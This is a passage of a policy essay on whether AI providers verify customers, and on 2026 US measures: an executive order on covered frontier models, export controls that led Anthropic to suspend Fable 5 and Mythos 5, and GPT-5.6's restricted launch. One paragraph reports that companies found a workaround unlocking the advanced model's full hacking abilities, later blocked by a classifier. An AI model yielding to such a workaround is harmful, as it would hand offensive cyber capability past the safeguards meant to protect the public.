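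Closed and open-weight models both keep improving, so a fixed check becomes less useful over time. A check that made sense in April may prevent almost nothing by the following January, when anyone can download a model with the same ability, but legitimate applicants still have to submit their passports. The provider can relax the check on that ability and apply it to newer ones. OpenAI already does something like this in Daybreak Blue, which loosens restrictions only on its older models.

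Governments can't easily close the gap by restricting open-weight models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the US government little room to regulate them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

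### Would a common rule remove the pressure?

Suppose checking customers costs a provider $5 million a year and drives $20 million in business to rivals that don't check. If the law made every provider check, those customers would have no laxer provider to go to, and the provider would lose only the $5 million. It would still lose some of the $20 million if customers could use an open-weight model or a foreign service outside the law's reach.

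Anthropic has long asked for common rules. On June 10, 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Two days later, the government blocked Anthropic's models, but not in the way he had proposed.

The administration had just set up a voluntary system through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones are "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order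 states that it doesn't authorize any mandatory license or approval before release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs the executive order |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| June 12 | The government applies export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organizations; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group only |
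| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |
| July 8 | The administration reportedly clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| Early August | Officials reportedly finish the voluntary framework but don't publish it |

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The export controls barred all foreign nationals from the two models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too, and the public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days.

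Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is an unusual example of too little vetting hurting legitimate users. If Anthropic had already collected every user's passport, it could have kept serving US citizens, though foreign users would still have lost access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, a company could use records it gathered to catch criminals to cut off users because of their citizenship, a risk that banks' identity records also carry.

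The two sides disagree about the danger. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic says the technique exposed only routine defensive work and that the government's letter gave no specifics. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped a serious threat or overreacted to a minor one. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

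Whichever account is right, the action failed as a common rule because it applied to only one developer. That developer's customers could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 while they waited, and in Anthropic's tests GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. A common rule is meant to keep rivals from gaining that advantage.

### GPT-5.6 and licensing by another name

OpenAI faced a similar limit two weeks later. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news". OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part, but PYMNTS reports that the administration approved them, which would mean that officials were vetting a private company's customers.

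In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that several steps together amount to a license, though no single one created it. The order disclaimed licensing, the government then blocked one company's models, and the next company agreed to a request it might otherwise have resisted. The think tank's political opponents have reason to discount its criticism of Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes a similar case, calling the order the start of an involuntary preapproval system.

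A license can at least give companies a clear rule. Four months after the order, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, pointed out that the framework was still secret. The public didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approval process "almost vibes-based". A company that doesn't know the standard can't plan for it or be sure that its competitors have to meet the same one.

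On a more favorable reading, the government has begun to build something useful. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would need an official test for when a model becomes dangerous, and that such a test is a stronger foundation than Biden's 2023 order provided. The paper seems right about the test. But because the test is classified, developers can't be sure that officials applied it fairly, and making the system mandatory would probably take an act of Congress. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit system that had no plausible basis in statute.

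### Large firms and official favorites

Requiring government review may favor large firms. A developer with billions in revenue can assign staff to a 30-day review, while a start-up with one product may run out of money waiting for the result. Customers can face a similar imbalance, since the first users of GPT-5.6 were a small set of US companies and Anthropic's first Mythos partners included Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. Anthropic's calls for regulation would look self-serving if the rules mainly burdened smaller competitors. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that critics accuse the company of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules for its own benefit.

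The executive order partly addresses this objection. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. A short list of famous partners leaves out organizations like these. Whether they benefit will depend partly on how many get access.

Critics worry even more about officials choosing who gets access. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democratic one, or that delays a model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Outsiders wouldn't know if either happened. The think tank wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic has asked for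 a similar process, set out in law and grounded in technical facts.

Delays in the US may also help foreign developers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the limits threaten to slow US innovation and give Chinese rivals an advantage in developing and selling competing models. If a rule covered only American companies, the competitive pressure on them would then come from foreign providers instead of domestic ones.

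None of the US measures requires an AI company to check its customers once a model is on general release, so a provider that asks for a passport can still lose customers to one that asks only for an email address. The executive order deals with which models need review and who gets them early, and the export controls on Fable 5 ended with a better filter, not a duty to verify users. The five principles that Amodei proposed in November don't cover customer checks either. The closest US precedent, the proposed identity rule for cloud companies, covers rented computing infrastructure.
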